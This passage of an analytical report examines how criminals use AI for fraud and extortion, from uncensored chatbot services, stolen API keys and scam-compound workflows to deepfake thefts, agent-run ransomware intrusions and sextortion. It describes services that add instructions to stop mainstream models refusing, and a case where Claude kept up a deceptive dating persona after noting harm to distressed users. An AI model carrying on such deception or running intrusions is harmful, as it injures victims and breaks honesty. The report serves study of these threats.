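Some of the uses discussed suit a group better than an individual. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes posts about call-centre assistants that suggest replies to a human operator and pass promising victims to live staff. Several elite forums had opened AI sections to attract specialists, and some posts offered help with setting up models at an hourly rate. Dupont expects scammers to profit from AI sooner and more systematically than malware writers.

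Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the clearest sign that open forums provide an incomplete picture of how criminals use AI. It describes well-known criminals who joined forces for a mass attack using a previously unreported software flaw. Google has high confidence that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and had a textbook style. Hughes and colleagues looked for this kind of success on the forums and didn't find it. Anthropic goes further and claims that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, which the section on extortion examines.

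### What sellers of criminal AI provide

Forum members can also buy access to AI models advertised as answering anything. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market with subscriptions, private customer support and delivery through chat apps. Memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 sells security services and so has an interest in making threats look serious, but it calls prices unstable and many brands short-lived, and regards some services as scams.

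Few sellers build their own model. Most put a new interface on a commercial model and add instructions meant to stop it from refusing, or they alter an open-weight model. In February 2026 Google reported that one service advertised as an independent model ran on commercial ones. In the Cambridge data, people who said they had developed an earlier product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known free method.

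| Product | What the buyer could get elsewhere | What the seller adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaged commercial model | The same model with its guardrails | A way around some refusals, until the developer blocks it |
| Altered open-weight model | Similar files, free to download | Hardware and setup |
| Stolen account or key | An ordinary paid account | A lower price and somebody else's identity |

Fewer new criminal chatbots appeared after the first excitement. Sophos, another security company, had counted ten by November 2023, but its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* reports only three new ones over the following year on the forums Sophos studied. Hughes and colleagues also saw discussion of these products decline from early 2024, as members turned to bypassing the guardrails of mainstream models. Much of the earlier discussion had been requests for free access.

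### Stolen keys and false resellers

Criminals who want a mainstream model can use somebody else's account. Companies that build AI into their software connect to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer to be billed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a supply chain for these keys. Thieves find keys that companies have left exposed in apps, websites or public code, or steal them from infected computers. The thieves sell the keys to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access. When one key stops working, the reseller switches to another.

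Sellers don't need much of a reputation to find customers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers new to the markets whose offers of access to several models quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Google reports that criminals register accounts automatically to exploit free trials.

A stolen API key gives the buyer access to a real model, which a repackaged chatbot may not. But the model is usually one that any paying customer can use. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models in the cases it published. One group tried to get access to an unreleased model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed.

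The saving is also small for many scams. At the 1.5 cents per conversation in Squire's study, 10,000 short conversations cost $150. A lone fraudster might care more about hiding behind the account's owner or regaining access after a ban. The saving matters more to someone who runs many agents for weeks. Anthropic describes a political hacker whose month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys, and extortionists who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the attackers had the skill to steal the keys themselves, while a less able criminal would have to buy them.

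Buyers can't be sure what they are paying for. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' login details, which it sold to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues noticed more scams of this kind on the forums in 2026.

Academics who buy cheap access seem to face the same problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in research papers. They tested 24 connections to models through three of these resellers. Eleven failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised, and three more differed substantially from the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, one Google model answered about 84% correctly through its official service and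 about 37% through the resellers. Such tests can't prove which model a reseller used. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. Criminals probably get no better treatment than academics, since they are unlikely to report fraud to the police.

### Who earns from the trade

Subscription sales are weak evidence that a criminal chatbot works. A seller with 300 subscribers at $50 a month would take in $15,000 a month even if none of them ever defrauded anyone, whereas a ransomware platform that takes a share of each ransom earns nothing from an affiliate who fails. Renewals would be better evidence. The many short-lived chatbot brands suggest that few customers stay, although sellers also change names to escape attention.

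Cheap products seem to give a lone buyer convenience and some anonymity more often than new abilities. Much of the reliable profit goes to the people selling access, who don't need a working scam or a way to launder a victim's payment. Expensive products may add new abilities. Rapid7 describes systems that connect a model to other criminal tools and automate parts of an operation. A group with a steady flow of victims could quickly recover a cost of several thousand dollars, but a lone fraudster who makes $10,000 a year would have to risk much of his income on a seller he can't trust.

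Prices could show whether this is changing. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well guardrails work by tracking the price of faked nude images, which one 2023 advertisement offered for about $1 each. The same approach could apply to text models. If guardrails became easier to get around, fewer people would pay for uncensored access, and its price should fall towards that of an ordinary account. Lone fraudsters would then keep more of what they earn with AI, and sellers of uncensored access would lose most of their business.

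## Scam operations and deepfake impersonation cases

AI companies can see criminals who never post on forums, because their investigators can read what people type into the models. The companies' case reports describe in detail which tasks scammers give to AI, but they contain much less about how much money the scammers made and almost nothing about how well they would have done without AI.

### Scam networks that used ChatGPT

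In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described networks it had banned that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. *Scam operations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that most of them had added AI to familiar scams, and that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation.

One Cambodian network sent Americans text messages inviting them to WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined saw about half a dozen people discussing their trades, including a supposed expert. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and used the model to translate it from Chinese in one go. Another Cambodian network asked for biographies of fake investment experts, pasted in messages from its targets and had ChatGPT reply in character. A Nigerian operation asked for advice on using social media adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America. In all three cases, people still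 ran the accounts, sent the messages and collected the payments.

A scam centre that was very likely in Myanmar also used the model to draw up schedules, write staff announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. This kind of help benefits only organisations, because a lone fraudster has no staff to manage.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a fuller picture of how one network divided the work. The network, very likely based in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men:

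1. Staff used ChatGPT to write adverts and paid to show them to men interested in things like golf and yachts.
2. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent each man on to the messaging service Telegram.
3. There, staff and automated replies continued the conversation and persuaded him to join a fake dating site.
4. A "mentor" took over and asked for increasingly large payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.
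5. Staff invented final fees to extract one last large sum, then blocked him.

The model also produced daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to eventually take from each victim. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, which may have been as valuable as the messages to victims, because managers who can give orders in any language can recruit workers in whichever country they want to target.

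The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. At $3,000 a day, the network would take about $1.1 million a year before paying for adverts and staff. The reported sums are also uncertain, because OpenAI values one demand for 20.5 million rupiah at $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

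OpenAI thinks targeted adverts were a key reason men responded, and that AI-written content alone did not determine how well the operations in its February report performed. A lone fraudster can also buy adverts, but a group with more money can buy more.

The same report covers at least six fake law firms, also very likely run from Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes into American English or a lawyer's style. They also used it to make fake professional credentials, including a New York bar association card. People still dealt with the victims on messaging apps and told them to pay in cryptocurrency. Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars each, again according to the scammers' own messages.

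A third Cambodian operation, probably in or near the city of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that staff used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations and make images of forged documents. They also used it to advertise for new "chatters" and to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. AI may have made it easier to control coerced workers as well as to deceive victims, and estimates of stolen money don't include the harm to those workers.

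OpenAI does not compare how any of these networks performed before and after adopting AI, so readers can't tell from its reports whether AI brought the networks new victims or only saved them wages.

Potential victims use the same tools. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This ratio is encouraging, but a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

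### Dating apps run by AI personas

A case Anthropic published in September 2026 went further, because the model held most of the conversations by itself. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users.

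Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one person could handle a message a minute for 12 hours a day, the studio would have needed about 230 people working every day to do the same work. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had a similar number of workers handling conversations, roughly 260.

About a quarter of the profiles still belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow. They took the live calls that Claude could not, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Their written conversations were partly automated: a smaller model suggested three replies and they tapped one. The studio could therefore hire people for short tasks without housing or guarding them as a scam compound does.

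It also cashed out in an unusual way. Users bought coins inside the apps to keep chatting, so the money arrived as many small purchases that looked like ordinary business income. A company that can keep its apps in the official stores and its payment services running has less need for money mules. Doing this takes technical staff and a convincing business, which favours an organised group, though a skilled programmer might manage a single app alone.

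Anthropic does not report the studio's income. If each of the 25,000 users had spent $10, the studio would have taken $250,000 in two weeks. Few users would have gone to the police over such a small loss.

Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of a legitimate companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the business made money, so guardrails that check one conversation at a time are poorly suited to this kind of fraud. In a few exchanges, including some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

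An earlier service could have helped much smaller operators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that was marketed to romance scammers. The bot wrote emotionally persuasive replies, improved profile pictures and supported several languages, so a user who spoke only Chinese could approach people in the United States, Japan or Korea. The user still had to find the targets, send the replies and collect the money.

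If every user of the bot earned an extra $100 a month, together they would gain $12 million a year. But Anthropic does not report what users earned or how many worked alone. Some may have been employees of scam compounds, and others may have tried the bot only once.

### How thieves took $25 million from Arup

Arup is a British engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

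The first accounts made the technology sound remarkable. Business Insider India cited a police statement that everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from public recordings. The Standard reported that four to six staff were in the meeting, and that the supposed finance chief mostly gave instructions before ending it in a hurry.

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a reply to a legislator in June 2024, says police believed that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using online clips of the executive. The fake finance chief never had to answer a question. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text. Playing a recording is much easier than imitating someone in a live conversation, so the theft required less advanced AI than early reports suggested.

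Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. All the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, and each account received about $5.1 million on average. At $9,000 per transfer, the amount in Florêncio and Herley's example of a money mule, the thieves would have needed more than 2,800 transfers. Their accounts must have been able to take in millions of dollars without an immediate block. A person working alone could make a video from public clips but would struggle to get such accounts without help. An organised group or a hired laundering service was therefore probably involved, though this isn't proof.

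The police were still investigating the Arup case when the government replied to the legislator in June. The reply mentions no arrests or recovered money in that case. Arup told reporters that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or compromised its internal systems. HCAMag's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed* quotes the company confirming that the thieves used fake voices and images.

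Victims of fraud in the region usually recover little. In a joint operation in April 2025, police from several countries intercepted about HK$160 million in cases that had cost victims more than HK$1.5 billion, according to the Hong Kong government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud*. The police therefore intercepted at most about 11% of the losses.

The two other deepfake frauds that Hong Kong police had recorded by May 2024 were much smaller than the Arup fraud. In one, a fake finance chief on a video call persuaded an employee of a trading company to transfer nearly HK$4 million. In the other, police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans. That group allegedly obtained HK$200,000 in about ten months, a thousandth of what the Arup thieves took in a week. Both groups could imitate faces, but the Arup thieves deceived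 someone who could authorise very large payments.

### Cloned voices and a man with a script

In November 2026, American prosecutors revealed an alleged scheme that took about $129 million from companies by using AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers. They have charged three men with taking part. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The charges are still allegations.

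The scheme typically began with an email from a supposed chief executive asking an employee to help with a confidential deal. On a phone or video call, the group then used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a well-known firm, who explained where to send the money. Prosecutors say that one of the defendants usually played the British lawyers, using a handwritten script. A person therefore still did the persuading, although AI may have disguised his voice.

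According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), prosecutors allege that the other two men laundered the proceeds. Victims sent money to accounts in nine countries, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) reports that one of the alleged launderers boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994 and had laundered more than $400 million in the past three years. (The title's figure is in Australian dollars.) If the boast is true, he started long before the AI that helped to deceive the victims existed, and he handled more than three times what the whole scheme took, so he must have had other customers.

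*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes the group as an international network, so the three defendants may be only part of it. Prosecutors list six victims that lost about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. With thousands of targets, the success rate would be around 1% or lower.

In a smaller case in Italy in early 2025, callers used a clone of defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice to ask wealthy business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police found the money in a Dutch account and froze it before the thieves could move it.

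Criminals can also use cloned voices to steal large sums from private individuals. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* reports that a Hong Kong man lost $1.27 million to criminals who sent him AI voice notes imitating his father. Voice notes don't require the impostor to answer questions in real time, so a lone fraudster could make them with a cheap cloning service, but would find it harder to receive more than a million dollars.

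Criminals may not need deepfakes even for the largest thefts. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes fraudsters who impersonated a company's chairman on WhatsApp and persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million for a fake acquisition. The outlet's summary does not mention AI. If the thieves used none, they stole more than the Arup thieves did by exploiting the same trust in a senior colleague, so the $25.6 million Arup lost is a poor measure of what AI added.

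### Where AI was necessary

AI was necessary if the same people could not have committed the crime at a similar cost with other tools, and merely convenient if it saved them time or wages. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody can repeat a theft without the AI and compare the results.

| Case | Actor | AI tool | Sum taken | Necessary or convenient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency | Organised network, very likely in Cambodia | Chatbot, writing and translation | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own account | Convenient |
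| Fake law firms | Organised network, very likely in Cambodia | Translation and fake credentials | Thousands of dollars per victim, unverified | Convenient |
| Poipet operation | Organised network | Writing, translation, images and office work | Total unknown | Convenient |
| Dating apps | App studio in China | AI personas | Not reported | Necessary at that scale with so few staff |
| Arup | Unidentified | Pre-recorded deepfake video | $25.6 million | Probably necessary to convince this employee |
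| Face-swap loans | Nine people arrested | Face-swapping software | HK$200,000 (about $26,000) | Probably necessary if lenders checked faces |
| Fake executives and lawyers | Three men charged, with alleged accomplices | Cloned voices and faces | About $129 million, allegedly | Unclear, since some victims might have paid anyway |
| Italian defence minister | Unidentified | Cloned voice | Nearly €1 million, later frozen | Probably necessary for anyone who knew his voice |
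| Voice notes from a father | Unidentified | Cloned voice | $1.27 million | Probably necessary |
| Singapore-based firm | Unidentified | None mentioned | $36.3 million | Apparently neither |

AI mostly improved work that the Cambodian networks' staff could already do, though workers who did not speak their victims' language may have needed it. Deepfakes let criminals imitate a particular person's face or voice, which is harder to do without AI. But the amounts stolen depended more on whom the criminals deceived and how much money those people could move than on whether the criminals needed AI.

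None of these cases has been traced to a lone offender. However, the published cases are not a fair sample of AI-assisted fraud, so this is not strong evidence against large gains for lone fraudsters.

### Which cases become public

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. That description fits a network of 4,700 fake personas, but probably not someone who asks a chatbot to translate ten messages to a supposed girlfriend.

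Networks are also easier to detect than lone fraudsters. Their accounts may share internet connections, payment details or instructions, so one suspicious account can lead investigators to the rest. The investigation of the Poipet network began with a tip from WhatsApp. A lone fraudster with one account and a few translation requests looks much like any other customer. OpenAI acknowledges that lone actors also misuse its models for fraud, but the detailed scam cases in its three reports concern networks or operations. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the Nigerian operation, which could have been very small.

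Each company also sees only how people use its own models. If the most capable groups mostly run open-weight models privately, these reports understate how much organised crime uses AI.

News coverage is skewed towards large losses. A single $25 million theft from a famous company makes international headlines, even though many small thefts can add up to more. Victims of lone fraudsters may never contact the police, or may report a fraud without knowing that it involved AI.

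People can also overestimate the role of deepfakes in fraud. An employee who has sent millions to a thief may find it less embarrassing to blame a perfect deepfake than a convincing email. Police can check the claim if the call was recorded, but phone calls often aren't. Failed attempts rarely become public, so a few spectacular thefts can make deepfakes seem more reliable than they are.

Arrest figures are skewed in a different way, toward people whose accounts were used for fraud. In the first eight months of 2025, Hong Kong police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, and the Hong Kong government reports that about 70% of them held accounts that fraudsters had used. These people are the easiest to find because their names are on the accounts. Most of them probably never chose a victim or wrote a message, so their arrests are weak evidence of who was using AI.

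## Extortion with stolen data, ransomware and faked images

Data extortion begins with a break-in, and AI agents can now do much of the technical work. Extortionists also need money mules less than most fraudsters do, because they normally demand cryptocurrency, which banks can't recover. They are most likely to fail at persuading the victim to pay, which the ransomware experts surveyed by Murray and colleagues gave about a 30% chance of success, lower than any technical stage.

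### Six operations that used Claude

The first two cases in this table come from Anthropic's August 2025 report, and the other four from its September 2026 report. The last two actors did not want money, but their cases illustrate what a person working alone and a state-linked group can do with the same models.

| Actor | Size | Reach | Demand or price | Payments reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist with a coding agent | Apparently one person | At least 17 organisations | $75,000 to more than $500,000 each | None |
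| Ransomware seller in the UK | Apparently one person | Number of buyers unknown | $400 to $1,200 per package | None |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Several separate operators | About 200 client organisations through one supplier | Not given | Two rewards totalling $7,000, by one attacker's account |
| Russian-speaking extortionists | Number of people unclear | Several companies | $1.5 million to $2.5 million from one victim's data | None |
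| French-speaking hacktivist | One person | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets | None | Not applicable |
| Russian espionage group | State-linked team | More than 20 organisations targeted | None | Not applicable |

The extortionist with the coding agent attacked all 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, within about a month. The agent copied and sorted their files, then used their financial records to work out how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes and suggested other ways to profit from the data, such as blackmailing individuals whose details were in it. If 30% of the victims had paid between $75,000 and $500,000 each, the extortionist would have made roughly $375,000 to $2.5 million.

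The ransomware seller had a safer business, because he could earn money even if his customers never extorted anyone. Anthropic found that he seemed unable to write or fix the difficult parts of the program without AI. A hundred sales would have brought in $40,000 to $120,000, but nobody has published his sales figures or shown that a buyer used the product successfully.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates worked on a much larger scale. One broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its clients. Another intrusion reached thousands of organisations in the same way. The attackers also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

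The Russian-speaking extortionists had already broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either from the victim or by selling the data.

### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the stronger claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. Anthropic's report encourages that reading in places, but a person who can get labour and tools from AI may still need the skill to know what to ask for.

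Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, without giving a score for any of them:

- On speed, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a first foothold to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
- On scale, another obtained access to accounts at more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- Depth appears to mean how much specialist knowledge an attacker can use and how far into a victim's systems they can get. The French-speaking hacktivist used a software flaw that nobody had documented before, and built a search engine covering tens of millions of stolen records so that people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

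The hacktivist, a single person, took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including details of party donors and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The Russian group stole hundreds of gigabytes, including email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and the development software for a drone's vision system.

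The hacktivist had more targets than the Russian group, but the targets were not equally hard. The hacktivist went after political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, while the Russian group's targets included defence ministries and intelligence bodies, which usually have better defences. The group's agents also rebuilt its attack software whenever security products began to recognise it, which matters a great deal to spies who want to stay hidden for months. An extortionist has less use for this, since he has to announce himself to get paid.

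AI can also narrow the gap between individuals and states as a ratio while widening it in absolute terms. Suppose that, without AI, a person working alone can complete one serious intrusion a year and a state team can complete 100. If AI raises those numbers to 10 and 200, the state's lead falls from 100 times to 20 times, but the difference grows from 99 intrusions to 190. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that individuals can do far more than they used to, but they can't show that states have gained less, because nobody knows how either would have done without AI.

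States keep advantages that have little to do with labour. A government can protect its hackers from arrest. Its arms industry can also use a stolen drone design, whereas the hacktivist could only publish what he or she had taken.

### Were these people beginners?

Most of these attackers apparently weren't beginners. The extortionist in the 2025 case gave the coding agent written guidance on his preferred methods, which a complete beginner could hardly have done. The hacktivist built several tools for the campaign, though with AI's help. In another case from the September report, a Chinese-speaking group attacked about 50 organisations. Two of its members were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

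AI still seems to have replaced some expertise. Anthropic writes that the opportunistic attackers often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. So they could attack companies whose technology they did not know without first finding a specialist. This fits the idea that AI helps people who know roughly what they want to do but lack the time, or the knowledge of a particular system, to do it.

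The ransomware seller is a better example of a beginner. But he could already have resold someone else's ransomware, so his case doesn't refute the forum evidence that novices gain little from AI. AI gave him a product of his own, but nobody has counted his sales, so it's unclear whether that was worth much.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a stronger case, in which a novice breached 14 companies with AI agents doing the routine work but left serious gaps in his own. A beginner who can break in but can't protect himself may soon be caught. In Becker's terms, AI has raised his possible income without lowering his chance of conviction by the same amount. It may even have raised that chance by letting him commit more offences before he learns to hide.

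### Did anyone pay?

Anthropic reports no ransom payment in any of these cases. The only payments it mentions are the two in the table, $2,000 and $5,000, which the attacker claimed to have collected as rewards for reporting security flaws to companies he had also broken into and extorted.

Some victims may have paid even though no payments were reported. Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, but it wouldn't normally see a cryptocurrency transfer between a victim and a criminal. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about paying. Still, a demand for $2.5 million is evidence only of what a criminal hoped to get, so adding up such demands would greatly overstate the gain from AI.

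Anthropic makes a more careful economic argument later in the report. AI reduces the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets that used to be too small become worth attacking. The expert estimates for ransomware illustrate this. An attack with a 3.3% chance of earning $100,000 is worth $3,300 on average. If the work costs $5,000, the attacker loses an average of $1,700 per attempt. If AI cuts the cost to $500, he gains $2,800. Even a small firm that could pay only $20,000 would then be worth attacking, though the average profit would be just $160.

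In Anthropic's cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing what they had stolen and turning it into money. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step, so more automation did not always mean more harm.

A known name may be worth more to an extortionist than more automation. Suppose that AI raises the number of successful break-ins from 5 to 20 for both an established gang and an unknown extortionist, and each demands $100,000 per victim. If 30% of the gang's victims pay, its income rises from $150,000 to $600,000. If only 5% of the unknown extortionist's victims believe his threats and pay, his income rises from $25,000 to $100,000. Both incomes quadruple, but the gang gains $450,000, six times his gain of $75,000. These percentages are invented, but they show why someone might want to work under the name of a group that victims already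 fear.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view of how attackers use AI than a handful of striking cases can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample omits some of those banned in that period.

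Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Most users (about 69%) used AI to prepare for attacks by developing tools or other capabilities, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. In the second half of the year, the researchers also saw more people with low or moderate skills using models during live attacks.

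Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

The score measures how concerning an account's activity was. It doesn't compare anyone's results with and without AI, so it can't fully support that conclusion. The researchers add its components instead of multiplying them so that they can flag dangerous activity before it harms anyone. Someone who writes working attack software but never uses it can therefore receive a substantial score without having gained anything.

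The rise from 33% to 56% has similar problems. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. One criminal can also open several accounts, and a gang can share one. The analysis sorts accounts by risk and skill, not by whether their users worked alone, and it covers spies and vandals as well as extortionists. It is reasonable evidence that unskilled people can get dangerous help, but much weaker evidence that they gain more than organised groups.

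### How ransomware gangs use agents

Other investigators have seen similar methods in established ransomware operations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates of two ransomware groups who targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the intrusions, but a human operator set the task for each victim and reviewed every step. The records contain 8,257 messages, about 133 per target. The operation also supplied infrastructure to partners in the ransomware trade, so it could profit from AI through its own attacks and by helping others attack.

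The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the gang used an AI agent only after receiving access to each victim's systems from someone else. A group that can regularly buy or otherwise obtain such access can use its agents more often than a newcomer who has to find every way in himself.

More fully automated attacks have appeared, but people still did part of the work. In July 2026 CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026) reported on what the security company Sysdig called the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. A human hacker had helped to prepare it. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an agent. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026)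 likens the hackers' new role to babysitting. One person can supervise several agents, so both lone extortionists and gangs can attack more victims without recruiting.

The most successful gangs may have been slower to adopt autonomous attack tools. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) finds that newer and lower-tier crews are experimenting with them, while affiliates of leading groups such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent". Gangs with reliable methods may have less to gain from an unpredictable agent, or experienced criminals may leave fewer traces of the tools they use. If the first explanation is right, smaller crews are currently gaining relatively more from AI.

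A modest improvement among the most active groups could add more to total losses than a larger one among small crews. Two groups carry out a third of ransomware attacks in the UK, according to data from the security company Cohesity cited in *The biggest change in ransomware* (Woollacott, 2026). If AI helped those two carry out 10% more attacks, the total would rise by about 3.3%. Small crews responsible for 5% of attacks would have to increase theirs by two-thirds to have the same effect.

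Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) includes a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. But the security companies Sophos and Huntress counted about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose by 41%, while the number of severe incidents it handled stayed level.

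Rapid7's figures are consistent with AI mostly adding easy, low-level attacks, whether by newcomers or by gangs making more attempts. If elite gangs had become much more dangerous, they should have caused more severe incidents. The figures reflect only one company's experience, though, and the survey doesn't separate extortion from espionage and other theft.

In the same article, the chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli security company, said that an American victim agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and asked the victim to wait. The gang may have been breaking in faster than it could collect ransoms. If other gangs have the same problem, automating more break-ins will add little to their income until they also automate negotiation or hire more people.

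Surveys of victims can't show how much AI contributed to attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* draws on a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, a cybersecurity company. Of the victims surveyed, 84% reported that attackers had used AI. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message or a piece of code, and the poll doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

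### Fake sexual images and fake kidnappings

Extorting individuals takes far less skill than breaking into a company. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to share sexual images of the victim, often with family and friends. Blackmailers used to need a real image, so they commonly spent time posing as a romantic interest to obtain one. With AI, they can make a fake from an ordinary photograph. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were doing this with pictures from social media, and that more victims had reported such fakes since April.

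Lone offenders gain a great deal from this change because they no longer have to win the victim's trust first. The forum advertisement offering fake nude images for about $1 each suggests that cost was hardly an obstacle even in 2023. The threat can work even though the image is fake, because the victim fears what other people will believe.

The FBI received more than 54,000 complaints about sextortion in 2024, with reported losses of about $33.5 million. The average was roughly $600 per complaint, though many victims pay nothing and others never report the crime. The figures include cases involving real images as well as fakes, so they don't measure how much AI added to the crime.

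Groups can still run sextortion on a larger scale than lone offenders. In July 2024 Meta said it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria that had attempted financial sextortion. It linked about 2,500 of them to a coordinated network of around 20 people, an average of about 125 accounts each. Meta did not say that AI had made this possible. A network that already manages so many accounts could use AI to message more people from each one, while a lone offender would first have to build up the accounts.

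Money is a particularly poor measure of harm here. In February 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone sent him an AI-made nude image of himself and demanded $3,000, less than one-twentieth of the smallest demand in the 17-organisation case.

Fake kidnapping also relies on panic. The caller claims to hold a relative and demands money before the family can check. Criminals did this long before AI, but a fabricated photograph or a cloned voice can make the claim more convincing. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering pictures from social media and sending them as supposed proof that the relative was alive. The images often contained mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo.

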